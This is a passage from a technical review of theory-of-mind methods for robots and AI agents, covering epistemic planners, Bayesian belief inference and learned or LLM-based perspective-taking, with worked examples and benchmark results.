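Under that definition, an agent stops knowing something as soon as it looks away. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2023) added memory in *Planning with Multi-Agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that people form justified beliefs about things they can't see by recalling what they saw before. In their model, an agent believes a value if it saw that value earlier and has seen no sign of a change since.

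The planner now works on the whole history of situations, $[s_0, \dots, s_n]$, and a new function $f_i$ turns this into the history as agent $i$ believes it to have been. For each variable at each moment, $f_i$ does the following:

1. Find the last moment at which the agent saw the variable.
2. Look up its value at that moment. If the history has no value there, take the nearest earlier one, or failing that the nearest later one.
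3. Compare the remembered value with the agent's present view. If the agent would be able to see the variable if it still had that value, and doesn't, discard the value.
4. Leave the variable blank if no value remains.

Agent $a$ believes φ if φ is true at the end of $f_a(\vec{s})$, where $\vec{s}$ is the actual history. The planner determines what $a$ thinks $b$ believes by computing $f_b(f_a(\vec{s}))$.

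*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives an example short enough to work by hand. A box contains the number 2. Agents $a$ and $b$ can each peek into it, though not at the same time, and each can see when the other is peeking. First $a$ peeks and steps back, then a hidden third party subtracts 1 from the number, and then $b$ peeks. A dash means the agent has no value for the number.

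| After this event | Number in the box | $a$ believes | $b$ believes | $a$ thinks $b$ believes | $b$ thinks $a$ believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| $a$ peeks | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| $a$ steps back | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Hidden party subtracts 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| $b$ peeks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When $a$ peeks, $b$ does not know the number but believes that $a$ sees it. After the subtraction, $a$ falsely believes the number is still 2, because that is what $a$ last saw.

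In the last row, each agent also wrongly thinks the other agrees with it. Agent $a$ sees $b$ peek, and in $a$'s version of history the box contains a 2, so $a$ assumes that $b$ has just seen a 2. Agent $b$'s history is blank at the moment when $a$ peeked and at every moment before that, so step 2 picks the nearest later value, the 1 that $b$ itself saw, and $b$ concludes that $a$ saw a 1. The programmer did not have to write any of this into the actions, because the rules for "peek" and "subtract" mention only the box and who is standing at it.

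Step 3 handles cases where an agent sees that something is missing. Suppose the nurse walks back to room 4 and the cart isn't there. She would see it if it were, so the function erases "room 4" and leaves her with no belief about where the cart is. If she then finds it in room 7, the newer sighting replaces the old one. Adding an entry to the history is enough to correct a false belief, whereas standard DEL has no sound way for an agent to recover from one.

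The method assumes that things stay as they were when somebody last saw them, which is reasonable for a parked cart but wrong for one rolling down a ramp. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2026) relaxes this by letting agents use their past observations to predict how a variable changes, so someone who saw a ball start to fall does not keep believing it is in mid-air. Hu's doctoral thesis, *Seen Is Believing* (2025), brings together the work on knowledge, belief and groups, and also examines how much completeness each way of evaluating beliefs loses in exchange for speed.

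### Beliefs held by a group

In the example, the agents never have common knowledge of anything about the number, because they never look at it together. But both believe that it is less than 3, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. By the usual definition, they have a common belief that it is less than 3.

The 2024 method finds common beliefs without working through an infinite series. It replaces the actual history with the histories that $a$ and $b$ each believe, then repeats this step on each resulting history until no new ones appear. In the example, it stops in the third round with three different histories, which end with the numbers 2, 1 and 2. All three numbers are below 3, so "the number is below 3" is a common belief. "The number is 2" is not, because one history ends with a 1.

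Agents can also pool what they have seen. Pooling beliefs is harder than pooling knowledge because beliefs may conflict. Many earlier definitions resolved conflicts by ranking the agents, whereas Hu and colleagues use the most recent sighting. Suppose one robot sees $x=1$ and $y=2$, a second robot later sees $y=4$, and a third robot sees $x=5$ after that. Together they believe that $x=5$ and $y=4$, even if $y$ has since changed.

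They tested the method on seven versions of the number problem and ten of Grapevine, a standard problem in which agents move between rooms and share secrets or lie about them. In these tests, Grapevine had four agents, two rooms and one secret. The planner used breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones.

| Goal in Grapevine | Plan length | Situations generated | Time (seconds) |
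|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief in the secret | 1 | 36 | 0.13 |
| Everyone believes it, without common belief | 4 | 1,474 | 11 |
| Everyone believes that everyone believes it, without common belief | 6 | 8,997 | 152 |

The second goal describes the position of John and Mary, who each knew where the ice-cream truck was but not that the other knew. In theory, the number of rounds needed to find a common belief can grow exponentially with the number of variables and the length of the history, but in these tests it averaged between 1.65 and 3.5. In the slowest problem, each evaluation took only about 11 milliseconds, but the search made 13,350 of them, which took about 142 of the 152 seconds. A search that looked at fewer situations would be much faster. Hu and colleagues had no other planner for group belief to compare theirs with.

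### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

The other established method translates a problem about nested beliefs, before planning starts, into one that an ordinary classical planner can solve. Muise, Belle and colleagues showed how to do this in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015) and gave the full version, called RP-MEP, in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (2021).

RP-MEP plans from the point of view of one agent, such as the robot. It represents the state as a set of statements, each of which is a chain of "she believes" or "she considers it possible" ending in a plain fact or its negation. For example, a statement could be "the nurse believes the porter believes the cart is in room 4". The designer fixes the maximum length of a chain in advance, and no statement may contain "or". These restrictions make the number of possible statements finite, so the compiler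 can give each one its own name and treat it as an ordinary fact.

A classical planner has no idea that these facts are related. The compiler therefore adds extra effects to every action, following a few rules:

- If an action makes a statement true, it also removes the opposite statement.
- It adds everything that follows from the new statement. Somebody who believes the cart is in room 7 also considers it possible that it is there.
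- If it removes a statement, it removes anything that would imply that statement.
- If the robot is unsure whether an effect has happened, it stops believing that the effect has not happened.

A further rule decides who finds out. The designer gives each action a condition $\mu_i$ under which agent $i$ notices it, for example being in the same room. Where an action has the effect $l$ under the condition $C$, the compiler adds a second effect for each agent:

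$$(C \to l) \;\Rightarrow\; (B_iC \wedge B_i\mu_i \to B_il)$$

Here $B_i$ means "agent $i$ believes". When the robot moves the cart, the nurse's belief changes to room 7 if she is there to see it. If she is on her break, the extra effect doesn't apply and "the nurse believes the cart is in room 4" stays in the state. The compiler applies the rule again to its own output until it reaches the maximum depth, which produces effects on what the nurse believes about the porter's beliefs. The designer can mark facts that everyone always knows, such as the layout of the ward, so that the compiler skips them.

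The drawback appears in Corridor, a problem in which agents walk along a row of rooms and make true or false announcements that people in the same and neighbouring rooms believe.

| Agents | Depth of belief | Facts after compiling | Compiling (seconds) | Planning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 16 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 56 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776 | out of memory |

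Compiling time grows exponentially with both depth and the number of agents. Muise and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because most of the interesting uses they have found need a depth of only 1 or 2. Their more practical tests are search-and-rescue problems, in which three or four agents look for survivors in a set of rooms and have to decide what to tell each other. In some versions, everybody must end up believing that everybody knows where the survivors are. RP-MEP solved all 20 problems in less than 27 seconds each, including one that needed a 73-step plan.

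Because the method uses an ordinary planner, it also benefits when planners improve. Replacing the planner from the 2015 work with a newer version cut planning time for one of the rescue problems from 1,608 seconds to 18, with no change to the method.

They also compared RP-MEP with EFP 2.0, which stores possible worlds, on Grapevine with four agents. At depth 1, RP-MEP took about half a second whether the goal had two parts, four or eight. EFP 2.0 took 39 seconds for two parts and 45 minutes for four, and did not finish within an hour for eight. These times overstate the difference between the two approaches, because EFP 2.0 solved the two-part problem in 0.67 seconds after the researchers removed by hand the facts irrelevant to the goal. With those facts removed, EFP 2.0 was ten times as fast as RP-MEP on the two-part goal at depth 2, though still slower on the four-part one. Greater depth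 makes little difference to EFP 2.0, which can also handle statements with "or".

Hu and colleagues used RP-MEP as their baseline in 2022. *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019), an early version of their paper, reported that the depth of nesting did not affect their planner's speed. The 2022 paper states more carefully that the time spent reasoning about knowledge grows polynomially with depth, while RP-MEP's grows exponentially. Their 2023 planner for belief was also faster than RP-MEP on most problems, except those, like Grapevine, with many possible actions at each step. On those problems its blind search was the bottleneck, whereas RP-MEP can use any search method available to classical planners.

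*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) uses RP-MEP's encoding in a planning framework for correcting other agents' mistaken beliefs about whether their plans will work.

### Planning for someone who leaves the room

Rachid Alami's group in Toulouse works on robots that each share a task with one person, whom the robot can't control. The main example in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) is cooking pasta. The stove has to be on and the water salted before the pasta goes in. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches the pasta from the next room, and either of them can add the salt.

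The designer divides the building into places and labels each fact as observable or inferable. Anyone in the kitchen can see that the stove is on, so that fact is observable. Nobody can see whether the water is salted, so the person can only infer it from having watched somebody add the salt. The planner keeps two values for every fact, the true one and the one the person believes. After each action it updates the person's values in two steps, which the researchers call situation assessment:

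1. If the person performed the action or was co-present with whoever did, she learns all of its effects.
2. She then learns the true value of every observable fact in the place where she is.

These rules let the planner predict what she will get wrong. Suppose the robot turns on the stove and salts the water while she is out. When she comes back, she sees that the stove is on but still believes the water has no salt.

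The robot corrects a false belief only if it would change her actions or their effects. To check this, the planner compares what she is likely to do next given what she believes with what she would do if she knew the truth. Her false belief about the salt is relevant because she might salt the water a second time. If the robot has also wiped the counter while she was away, her belief that it is still dirty doesn't affect her cooking, so the robot doesn't mention it. For relevant beliefs, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts that would correct her actions and adds an announcement of those facts to the plan.

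It also considers a plan with no announcement, in which the robot turns on the stove but waits to add the salt until she is back and watching. She therefore never forms the false belief, and the robot avoids speaking, which could be tiresome in a noisy kitchen.

Favier and colleagues generated 512 problems in each of three settings: cooking, packing boxes and servicing a car. The problems differed in who started and in what the person initially believed. The new planner found a valid plan for all 1,536. Their earlier planner, which keeps separate beliefs for the person but has no situation assessment, solved 18.7%. Its score was low largely because of the test's design, in which the person began with a false belief in seven of every eight problems. The earlier planner solved all the others.

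False beliefs came up in more than 87.5% of the problems, but only 72.6% of the plans included an announcement. Allowing the robot to delay actions, provided this didn't keep the person waiting, lowered the share with an announcement to 68.1%.

### What a record leaves out

The pasta planner cannot represent doubt, so the person either knows the truth or confidently believes something false. When she returns to the kitchen, she is certain that there is no salt in the water, whereas a real cook who had left a robot alone with the salt might well wonder and taste it. She also cannot notice that something is missing, as the nurse did in room 4. If she wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen, standing in the kitchen does not change her mind, because the planner has no fact for "the pasta is not here". The planner has to treat this as a relevant false belief and have the robot tell her.

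The other two methods allow some doubt. Justified perspectives can leave a value blank, and RP-MEP can represent that someone considers both the salt and its absence possible. Neither deals well with alternatives. Suppose the woman knows that her glasses are in one of two closed boxes, and she sees the robot open box 1 and find nothing. She will conclude that they are in box 2, but a record of sightings has no entry for box 2, so the location of the glasses stays blank. The fast version of Hu and colleagues' logic even counts "it is 1 or it is not 1" as unknown if an agent has never seen the number in the box. They also define a complete version that gets such cases right, but its running time is exponential.

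The two diners with sauce on their faces need this kind of reasoning too. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which is an "or" statement that RP-MEP cannot store. Cathy learns about her own face only by ruling out the alternative, so the model has to represent that alternative, as possible worlds do and a record of what each person saw does not.

Records are also only as accurate as the robot's own information. Favier and colleagues assume that the robot is never wrong about the world, and that it learns what the person did even when it couldn't see her. A real robot would sometimes, like Ayla, overlook something that the other person saw.

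Justified perspectives also complicate the search, because beliefs depend on the past and two situations with the same present facts can differ in what people believe. The planner must track histories, so standard search methods, which look only at the current situation, may not suit it. In the coin-flip test, the 2021 DEL planner gained its speed by discarding history that no longer mattered.

### Cubes in closed boxes

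Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) return to possible worlds in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, but only to represent what the person missed. In one example, a red cube, a yellow cube and two boxes are on the main table, and a white cube is on another table. The robot and the person have to put the cubes away so that cubes from different tables end up in different boxes, and either box can be used for either table. Only the person can walk to the other table, and the robot can keep working while she is there.

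In the simplest version, which has only the red and white cubes, the robot puts the red cube into box 1 while she fetches the white one. As far as she knows, the red cube could still be on the table, or it could be in the robot's hand, box 1 or box 2. When she returns, she can see that it isn't on the table or in the robot's hand, which leaves the two boxes. If the boxes are transparent, she can also see which one it is in.

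If they are transparent, she sees the red cube in box 1 and puts the white one in box 2, so the robot has no reason to speak.

If they are opaque, she cannot continue. Putting the white cube in box 2 is right in one of her two possible worlds and wrong in the other, and the planner assumes that she acts only when her next step works in every world she considers possible. The robot can wait for her to ask and then answer. If she does nothing, the robot tells her that box 2 is empty. Either way, she is left with one possible world and can continue.

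The yellow cube gives the robot another option. It puts the red cube into box 1 while she is away but holds on to the yellow one until she returns, then places it in box 1 in front of her. Cubes from the main table belong together, so she can work out, without either of them speaking, that the red cube is also in box 1 and that box 2 is free.

With the opaque boxes, the 2023 planner would have assumed she believed both boxes were still empty, expected her to choose box 1 by mistake, and had the robot speak up as soon as she came back. The newer planner can represent her uncertainty, so it can let her ask, or avoid the question by saving a cube.

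This flexibility takes a lot of computing time. Shekhar and colleagues varied the number of cubes and the number of actions the robot could take while the person was away.

| Cubes | Robot actions during absence | Boxes | Robot speaks | Most worlds at once | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 2 | transparent | no | 4 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | up to 2 | opaque | yes | 4 | 14 seconds |
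| 3 | up to 2 | transparent | no | 7 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | up to 2 | opaque | yes | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | up to 4 | transparent | no | 14 | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| 3 | up to 4 | opaque | yes | 14 | 3 hours 29 minutes |

Each extra action the robot might take while the person is out multiplies the number of things she might think it has done, and the planner has to prepare for her choices in every case. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend the planner for short, face-to-face tasks. It computes the whole plan before anyone starts, so she would not have to wait through the hours of computation, but it could not handle a task with many cubes or a long absence.

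## Inferring or learning what others believe

The planners described so far depend on a programmer to list the relevant facts, specify what each action changes and decide who can notice it. Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this for a working building. They would have the robot estimate beliefs from what people do, or train it on examples.

A logical model cannot use a robot's camera images until they have been converted into facts such as "the red cube is in box 1". Dissing and Bolander's robot got the false beliefs right in every trial, but in most trials it failed to detect an action. In *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023) argue that hand-written models take a long time to build and do not extend easily to input as rich as images.

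A log of sightings also has gaps. A robot that starts its shift at noon has no record of what the nurse saw that morning. But if she walks past room 7, where her cart is, and heads for room 4, she probably thinks the cart is in room 4. Her behaviour is evidence of her belief even when nobody recorded how she formed it.

Facts and actions that the designer did not foresee are another problem for symbolic models. Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026), in *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, call these models brittle in open-world settings, where events are partly random, and say that exact reasoning about nested beliefs quickly becomes intractable. Alami knows such models first-hand, since his group built the pasta planner and the cube planner, which needed hours for three cubes.

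### Working backwards from a reach

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT developed Bayesian theory of mind as an account of how people read each other. It assumes that a person acts to get what she wants, at little cost, given what she believes. From that assumption one can calculate how likely each action is for any combination of belief and goal. An observer who sees the action can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards:

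$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g)$$

Here $b$ is the belief, $g$ the goal and $a$ the action. The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave to that belief and goal beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two closed boxes stand on a shelf, one with gloves and the other with masks. The gloves were in box 1 this morning, but a porter has since swapped the contents. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the nurse didn't notice the swap, and an 80% chance that she wants gloves, because she is about to change a dressing. Assume that 90% of the time, she reaches for the box she thinks holds what she wants. She reaches for box 1.

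| She wants | She thinks the gloves are in | Prior | Chance of reaching for box 1 | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gloves | box 1 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.79 |
| gloves | box 2 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| masks | box 1 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| masks | box 2 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.13 |

She has the outdated belief in the first and third rows. Together they come to 81%, up from 60%, so the robot has good reason to mention the swap before she opens the box.

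The robot can learn from her reach only because it has some idea of what she wants. If it thought she was equally likely to want gloves or masks, the probability that she missed the swap would stay at 60%, because a nurse who wants masks and saw the swap would also reach for box 1. If it were certain that she wanted gloves, the probability would rise to 93%.

The figure of 90% comes from a rule called softmax, which allows for imperfect choices:

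$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

$U(a)$ is how good action $a$ looks to someone with that belief and goal. If the right box is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, then β = 2.2 gives her a 90% chance of choosing the right box. At β = 0 she would choose at random, and at very high values she would almost never make a mistake.

For a series of actions, the observer repeats the multiplication for each action. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives every combination of goal and initial situation a weight equal to its prior, then multiplies that weight by the likelihood of each new action. This allows exact inference when there are few combinations and actions have predictable effects.

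### The student and the food trucks

People also learn things as they move, so a full model needs to include what they see. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for a single action as

$$P(b_0, b_1, d, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, d, s)$$

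It follows the order of events when read from right to left. A person starts with a belief $b_0$ and desires $d$ in a situation $s$. What she sees, $o$, depends on the situation and changes her belief to $b_1$. She then acts on $b_1$ and $d$.

In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but not the Lebanese truck parked in a second spot behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. A record of what he had seen would contain nothing about the second spot before he looked, but the Bayesian model infers that he had a belief about it because his detour would otherwise make no sense.

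Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler model, in which the student always knows where every truck is, could not predict the belief ratings (−0.02). However, rules of thumb about which way he was walking, with weights fitted to the ratings, predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77) but desires less well (0.62).

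A second experiment distinguished the Bayesian model from the rules of thumb. Participants watched someone search for a favourite food cart and had to say where each cart was without seeing the carts. Their answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the Bayesian model's and 0.61 with those from the rules of thumb. A robot could use the same inference to learn about places it can't see. If a nurse looks into room 7 for her cart and immediately turns back, the cart is probably not there.

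These studies tested whether the model matches people's judgements, not whether those judgements are correct, and the scenes were small grids. Finding the best plan for someone with incomplete information is intractable in general, and the observer has to do it for every belief and goal it considers.

Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi's *Where is My Favourite Toy?* (2024) puts a version of the model into a simulated robot that tidies a playground. One simulated person puts a skateboard in a storage room and goes outside, and another takes it and leaves a ball in its place. The robot correctly estimated that the first person still expected to find the skateboard there, and revised the estimate when that person came back and saw the ball. The simulated people followed scripted paths, and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves.

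A programmer still has to supply the goals, the possible beliefs and the planning model. Language models can do some of this work. In *MMToM-QA* (2024), a language model receives a description of the situation, a goal and a belief, and estimates how likely the observed action is. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of which mental states to model, adjusting the model until it suits the question.

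### Generating what the other person sees

LEAPT, the 2023 system by Chen and colleagues, learns from images instead of using a hand-written list of possible worlds. During training, the robot receives its own camera images and images that show everything relevant to the task. In use, it has only its own images and the other person's position.

The researchers first tried a standard neural network that compresses everything into one internal state. When part of the scene was out of sight, it tended to produce a single blurry average of the possibilities. They therefore split the state into a part $s$ for what the robot can see and a part $h$ for what it can't. Training teaches the network to generate plausible values of $h$ from $s$, so that repeated draws give different complete scenes. The robot then estimates a person's belief in four steps:

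1. Draw one possible version of the whole scene, including the hidden part.
2. Turn it into an image that shows everything.
3. Generate what the person would see of that scene from where she is.
4. Run a copy of the robot's own model on those generated views, and draw a belief from it.

Repeating this many times gives a range of beliefs with their probabilities. Suppose the robot cannot see into a box but the person can. In some draws the box holds a drill and she believes it does, and in others the box is empty and she believes it is empty. She is right in every draw, so the robot can conclude that she knows what is in the box, even though the robot does not. The possible-worlds method gave the same result for the woman who watched the robot peek into box 1, but a programmer had to supply the worlds.

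Chen and colleagues tested the system on three simulated tasks. In a false-belief test, a person sees which of two boxes holds a drill and walks away, and the robot may then switch the boxes. In another, the person looks at one of six objects on a screen that the robot can't see, and describes it by colour, type or both. In the last, the robot holds a table that hides a peg and its hole, and only the person can see how far apart the peg and hole are. The training sets were small, at 30, 100 and 300 short sequences of random actions.

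The researchers compared each estimate with the ideal one for the information available. LEAPT's estimates were generally closer to the ideal than those of two networks without the split. When the boxes had been switched, those networks failed to infer that the person held a false belief. LEAPT did worse in one situation, when the person had fully described the object on the screen but its estimate remained less certain than it should have been.

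Twelve people from a university then did the screen and table tasks in virtual reality while the robot asked them questions. LEAPT's estimates were again significantly closer to the ideal than either network's (p < 0.001). However, the researchers derived the ideal from what participants said. If someone said she saw a table, the ideal estimate gave every kind of table an equal chance, even though she could see exactly which one it was. The study therefore measured how well the robot used participants' answers. It included no false beliefs and did not test whether the robot became a better helper.

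### Moving a belief from one viewpoint to another

LEAPT generates images and then interprets them, whereas the 2026 method by Alcedo and colleagues converts the robot's own belief directly into an estimate of the other agent's belief. Both beliefs are probability distributions over a small set of learned variables that describe the surroundings.

The mathematics goes back to a question about drifting particles that Erwin Schrödinger posed in 1931. If one knows how the particles tend to move, where they were at the start and where they were at the end, what is the most likely way they got from one to the other? The answer is called a Schrödinger bridge. Here the robot's belief $b_0$ takes the place of the starting positions, and the other agent's belief $b_n$ takes the place of the final ones. The usual movement is a learned model $\dot T$ of how the surroundings change from an agent's viewpoint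 as it acts. The bridge is the corrected model $\bar T$ that connects the two beliefs while departing as little as possible from the learned one:

$$\min_{\bar T}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}_{\bar T} \,\|\, \mathbb{P}_{\dot T}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_0 = b_0,\; p_n = b_n$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution over whole sequences of states, and $p_0$ and $p_n$ are its first and last steps. The solution adjusts each step of the learned model by a ratio of weights:

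$$\bar T_t(x' \mid x, a) = \dot T(x' \mid x, a)\, \frac{\psi_{t+1}(x')}{\psi_t(x)}$$

The weight ψ is high for states from which the required outcome is easy to reach. Suppose the learned model gives equal chances that the corridor around the corner is clear or blocked, and the weights of these two states are 0.9 and 0.3. The weight of the current state is their average under the model, 0.6. The corrected probabilities are then 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 75% for clear and 25% for blocked.

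The robot does not know $b_n$, the belief it is trying to estimate, so a neural network learns to predict the weights in advance. During training, a single agent working alone in the environment supplies examples of beliefs from other viewpoints. When the robot meets a person, it estimates her belief by applying the learned model and the predicted weights to its own belief, her position relative to the robot, and a series of moves that a planner proposes for her.

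Alcedo and colleagues have preliminary results from a simulated grid world in which a robot follows another agent to an unknown destination. The robot earns rewards for staying close to the agent and keeping it in view, and loses them for collisions. Over five training runs, the robot with the bridge learned faster and earned more reward than robots that used the learned model without the correction or received random beliefs.

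It also outperformed a robot that received the other agent's true current belief. The researchers attribute this to context, because their robot's estimate draws on the history of what happened, while the true belief came without that history. An estimate cannot be more accurate than the truth, so higher rewards alone don't show that the robot estimated beliefs well.

### Prompting a language model to take a perspective

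Software agents built on large language models can read a story or a chat log and answer in words, so nobody has to define the possible beliefs in advance. But like Wimmer and Perner's three-year-olds, they have trouble setting aside what they know and a character doesn't, because they have read the whole story. SimToM (Wilf et al., 2024) addresses this with two prompts. The first asks the model to pick out the events the character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the question from the character's position.

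Several methods from 2026 refine the filter and resemble the record-keeping planners. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) keeps the events a character observed, discards the others and fills the gaps with what the character would go on believing. For a nested question, it applies the same procedure to the result for the next character, much as Hu and colleagues apply one agent's function to another's. The prompt in *UserHarness* (2026) states the principle of inertia as a rule: an agent that does not observe a change keeps its earlier belief. *Who Knows What* (2026) stores what each agent saw, heard or did, together with the source. If the porter says that the cart is in room 7, the record contains his statement and not the cart's position, which is sensible because he may be wrong.

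If the first prompt wrongly filters out an event, the model cannot recover it in the second. *PICTURE* (2026) therefore keeps the whole story. The model identifies which events the character knows about, then uses this to reason from the original story.

*MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) uses perspective-taking in conversations between agents that play the video game Minecraft by writing code. When a weak agent fails, it can ask a stronger one for help. When a message arrives, one call to the language model updates a stored description of what the partner perceives, believes, wants and does. In another call, the model takes the partner's perspective and describes what the partner understands and probably needs. The agent then writes its reply.

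GPT-4 was the expert, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, was the learner. The task was to collect a block of dirt. The researchers ran 24 trials in each condition.

| Rounds of conversation | Success with perspective-taking | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% |

The final gap of 13 points is three trials out of 24, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the conversation. Replacing the structured description of the partner with a plain two-step prompt lowered the score by one trial out of 24 on each of two harder tasks.

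The step went wrong in one sample from the experiments. The learner wanted to collect a log and thought that it needed an axe first, although players in Minecraft can break trees with their bare hands. The expert treated this false belief as knowledge, writing in its summary that the learner "knows that a wooden axe is necessary". The expert therefore explained how to make an axe, which requires wood.

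Two equally weak agents could also reinforce each other's mistakes. When the task was to collect dirt and wood, none of the three models tested did better with a partner of the same kind than alone, and most did worse. But after some coaching from GPT-4, pairs of Mixtral agents improved from 62% to 79% over seven rounds by talking to each other. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the failures may be less common now.

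### Learned tokens

A written summary of a partner's thinking usually gives only one guess. If a cook may be heading for either the onions or the plates, "she is getting onions" leaves out the plates. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model represent its partner in vectors, the lists of numbers it uses internally, because a vector can combine several possibilities. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each one into a vector. ToM2Vec adds ten tokens that correspond to no word.

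In training, two copies of one small model, Qwen3-8B, play together. The partner writes out its private reasoning, and the method takes ten vectors from the model's internal states along that text: one from the start, one from the end and eight from evenly spaced parts in between. The other agent sees only its own side of the game and has to produce ten vectors that point in the same directions. The training loss is

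$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k), \qquad K = 10$$

where $\hat z_k$ is the agent's vector and $z_k$ the one from the partner's reasoning. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, so a perfect match gives a loss of 0. Winning the game plays no part in the loss. In use, the agent produces its ten vectors first and then reasons and acts with them in its context. This adds about 10% to its response time.

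Sivakumaran and colleagues measured cooperation mainly in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. The scores below are averages over 30 games in each of three kitchens. They also asked the agent to choose from six options what its partner thought the agent was doing, and gave it a false-belief test in which one player stores three ingredients in cupboards and leaves, another moves them, and the agent has to say where the first player will look.

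| Method | Overcooked score | Partner's belief | False-belief test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 94.7 | 41.7% | 74% |
| Prompt to consider the partner | 96.4 | 40.0% | 82% |
| SimToM | 96.7 | 43.7% | 84% |
| Training to describe the partner in words | 97.6 | 46.7% | 86% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 98.7 | 44.0% | 88% |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 52.3% | 88% |
| Partner's real plans supplied | 117.7 | – | – |

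ToM2Vec closed about half of the gap in score between the untrained model and one that is told its partner's plans. At 20 points a soup, the gain is little more than half a soup per game, but it is larger than the gain from any prompt. The agent also improved with partners it had never trained with, including GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, with which the gain averaged 17.3 points.

The false-belief result is weaker evidence because a majority vote, which involves no special attention to beliefs, did as well as ToM2Vec and better than SimToM. In a negotiation game, the share of talks ending in a deal rose from 62% to 71% over 100 games, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

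### What the estimates depend on

Bayesian theory of mind relies on people acting sensibly. In the example, the nurse reached for the box she believed was right 90% of the time. If she is tired and does so only 60% of the time, her reach for box 1 should raise the probability that she missed the swap only from 60% to 66%. A robot that still assumes 90% will raise it to 81%. It will therefore be overconfident about what people believe when they are distracted or in a hurry.

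*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) reports an experiment with food trucks in which five of the 78 scenes showed a student taking a route that no belief or desire could justify. These scenes accounted for most of the model's largest errors, and the 2017 study left the corresponding five out of its analysis. People on a real ward often take such routes because they forget things, stop to talk or change their minds.

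The playground robot made a related mistake. When the simulated person put the skateboard away before going for a walk, the model inferred that the person preferred the ball, though the researchers had assumed no preference. The model could explain actions only by the goals it had been given, which did not include going for a walk. Hellou and colleagues also tried several values for the number that controls how strongly the model reacts to an unexpected change, then set it by hand.

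Learned models need less of this design work, but they depend on their training data. Training LEAPT requires images that show everything, and Chen and colleagues warn that too few views of the world may leave it unable to handle complex environments. Training ToM2Vec requires the private reasoning of a partner model of the same kind, which a human partner cannot provide.

LEAPT and the Schrödinger-bridge method also assume that the other agent perceives the world as the robot does, only from a different position. This is a poor assumption when the robot has a laser scanner at ankle height and the other agent is a nurse who sees the tabletop. LEAPT's model of the person leaves out trust and emotion too.

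The more of a system is learned, the harder it is to check which beliefs it attributes to someone. The Bayesian model outputs a table of probabilities, and anyone who disagrees with it can look for the faulty prior or likelihood. With LEAPT, the researchers had to turn internal states back into images and run a separate classifier on the images to find out which belief the states represented.

ToM2Vec's ten vectors cannot be read directly, so Sivakumaran and colleagues tested them indirectly. In 98.6% of cases, the partner's real reasoning was easier to predict from vectors derived from its actual situation than from vectors derived from an altered one. When they moved the partner step by step towards the onions or the plates, the predictions shifted accordingly. These tests show that the vectors carry information about the partner in general, but they would not help a ward manager find out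 why a robot failed to tell a particular nurse that her cart had moved.

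## Coordinating without modelling other minds

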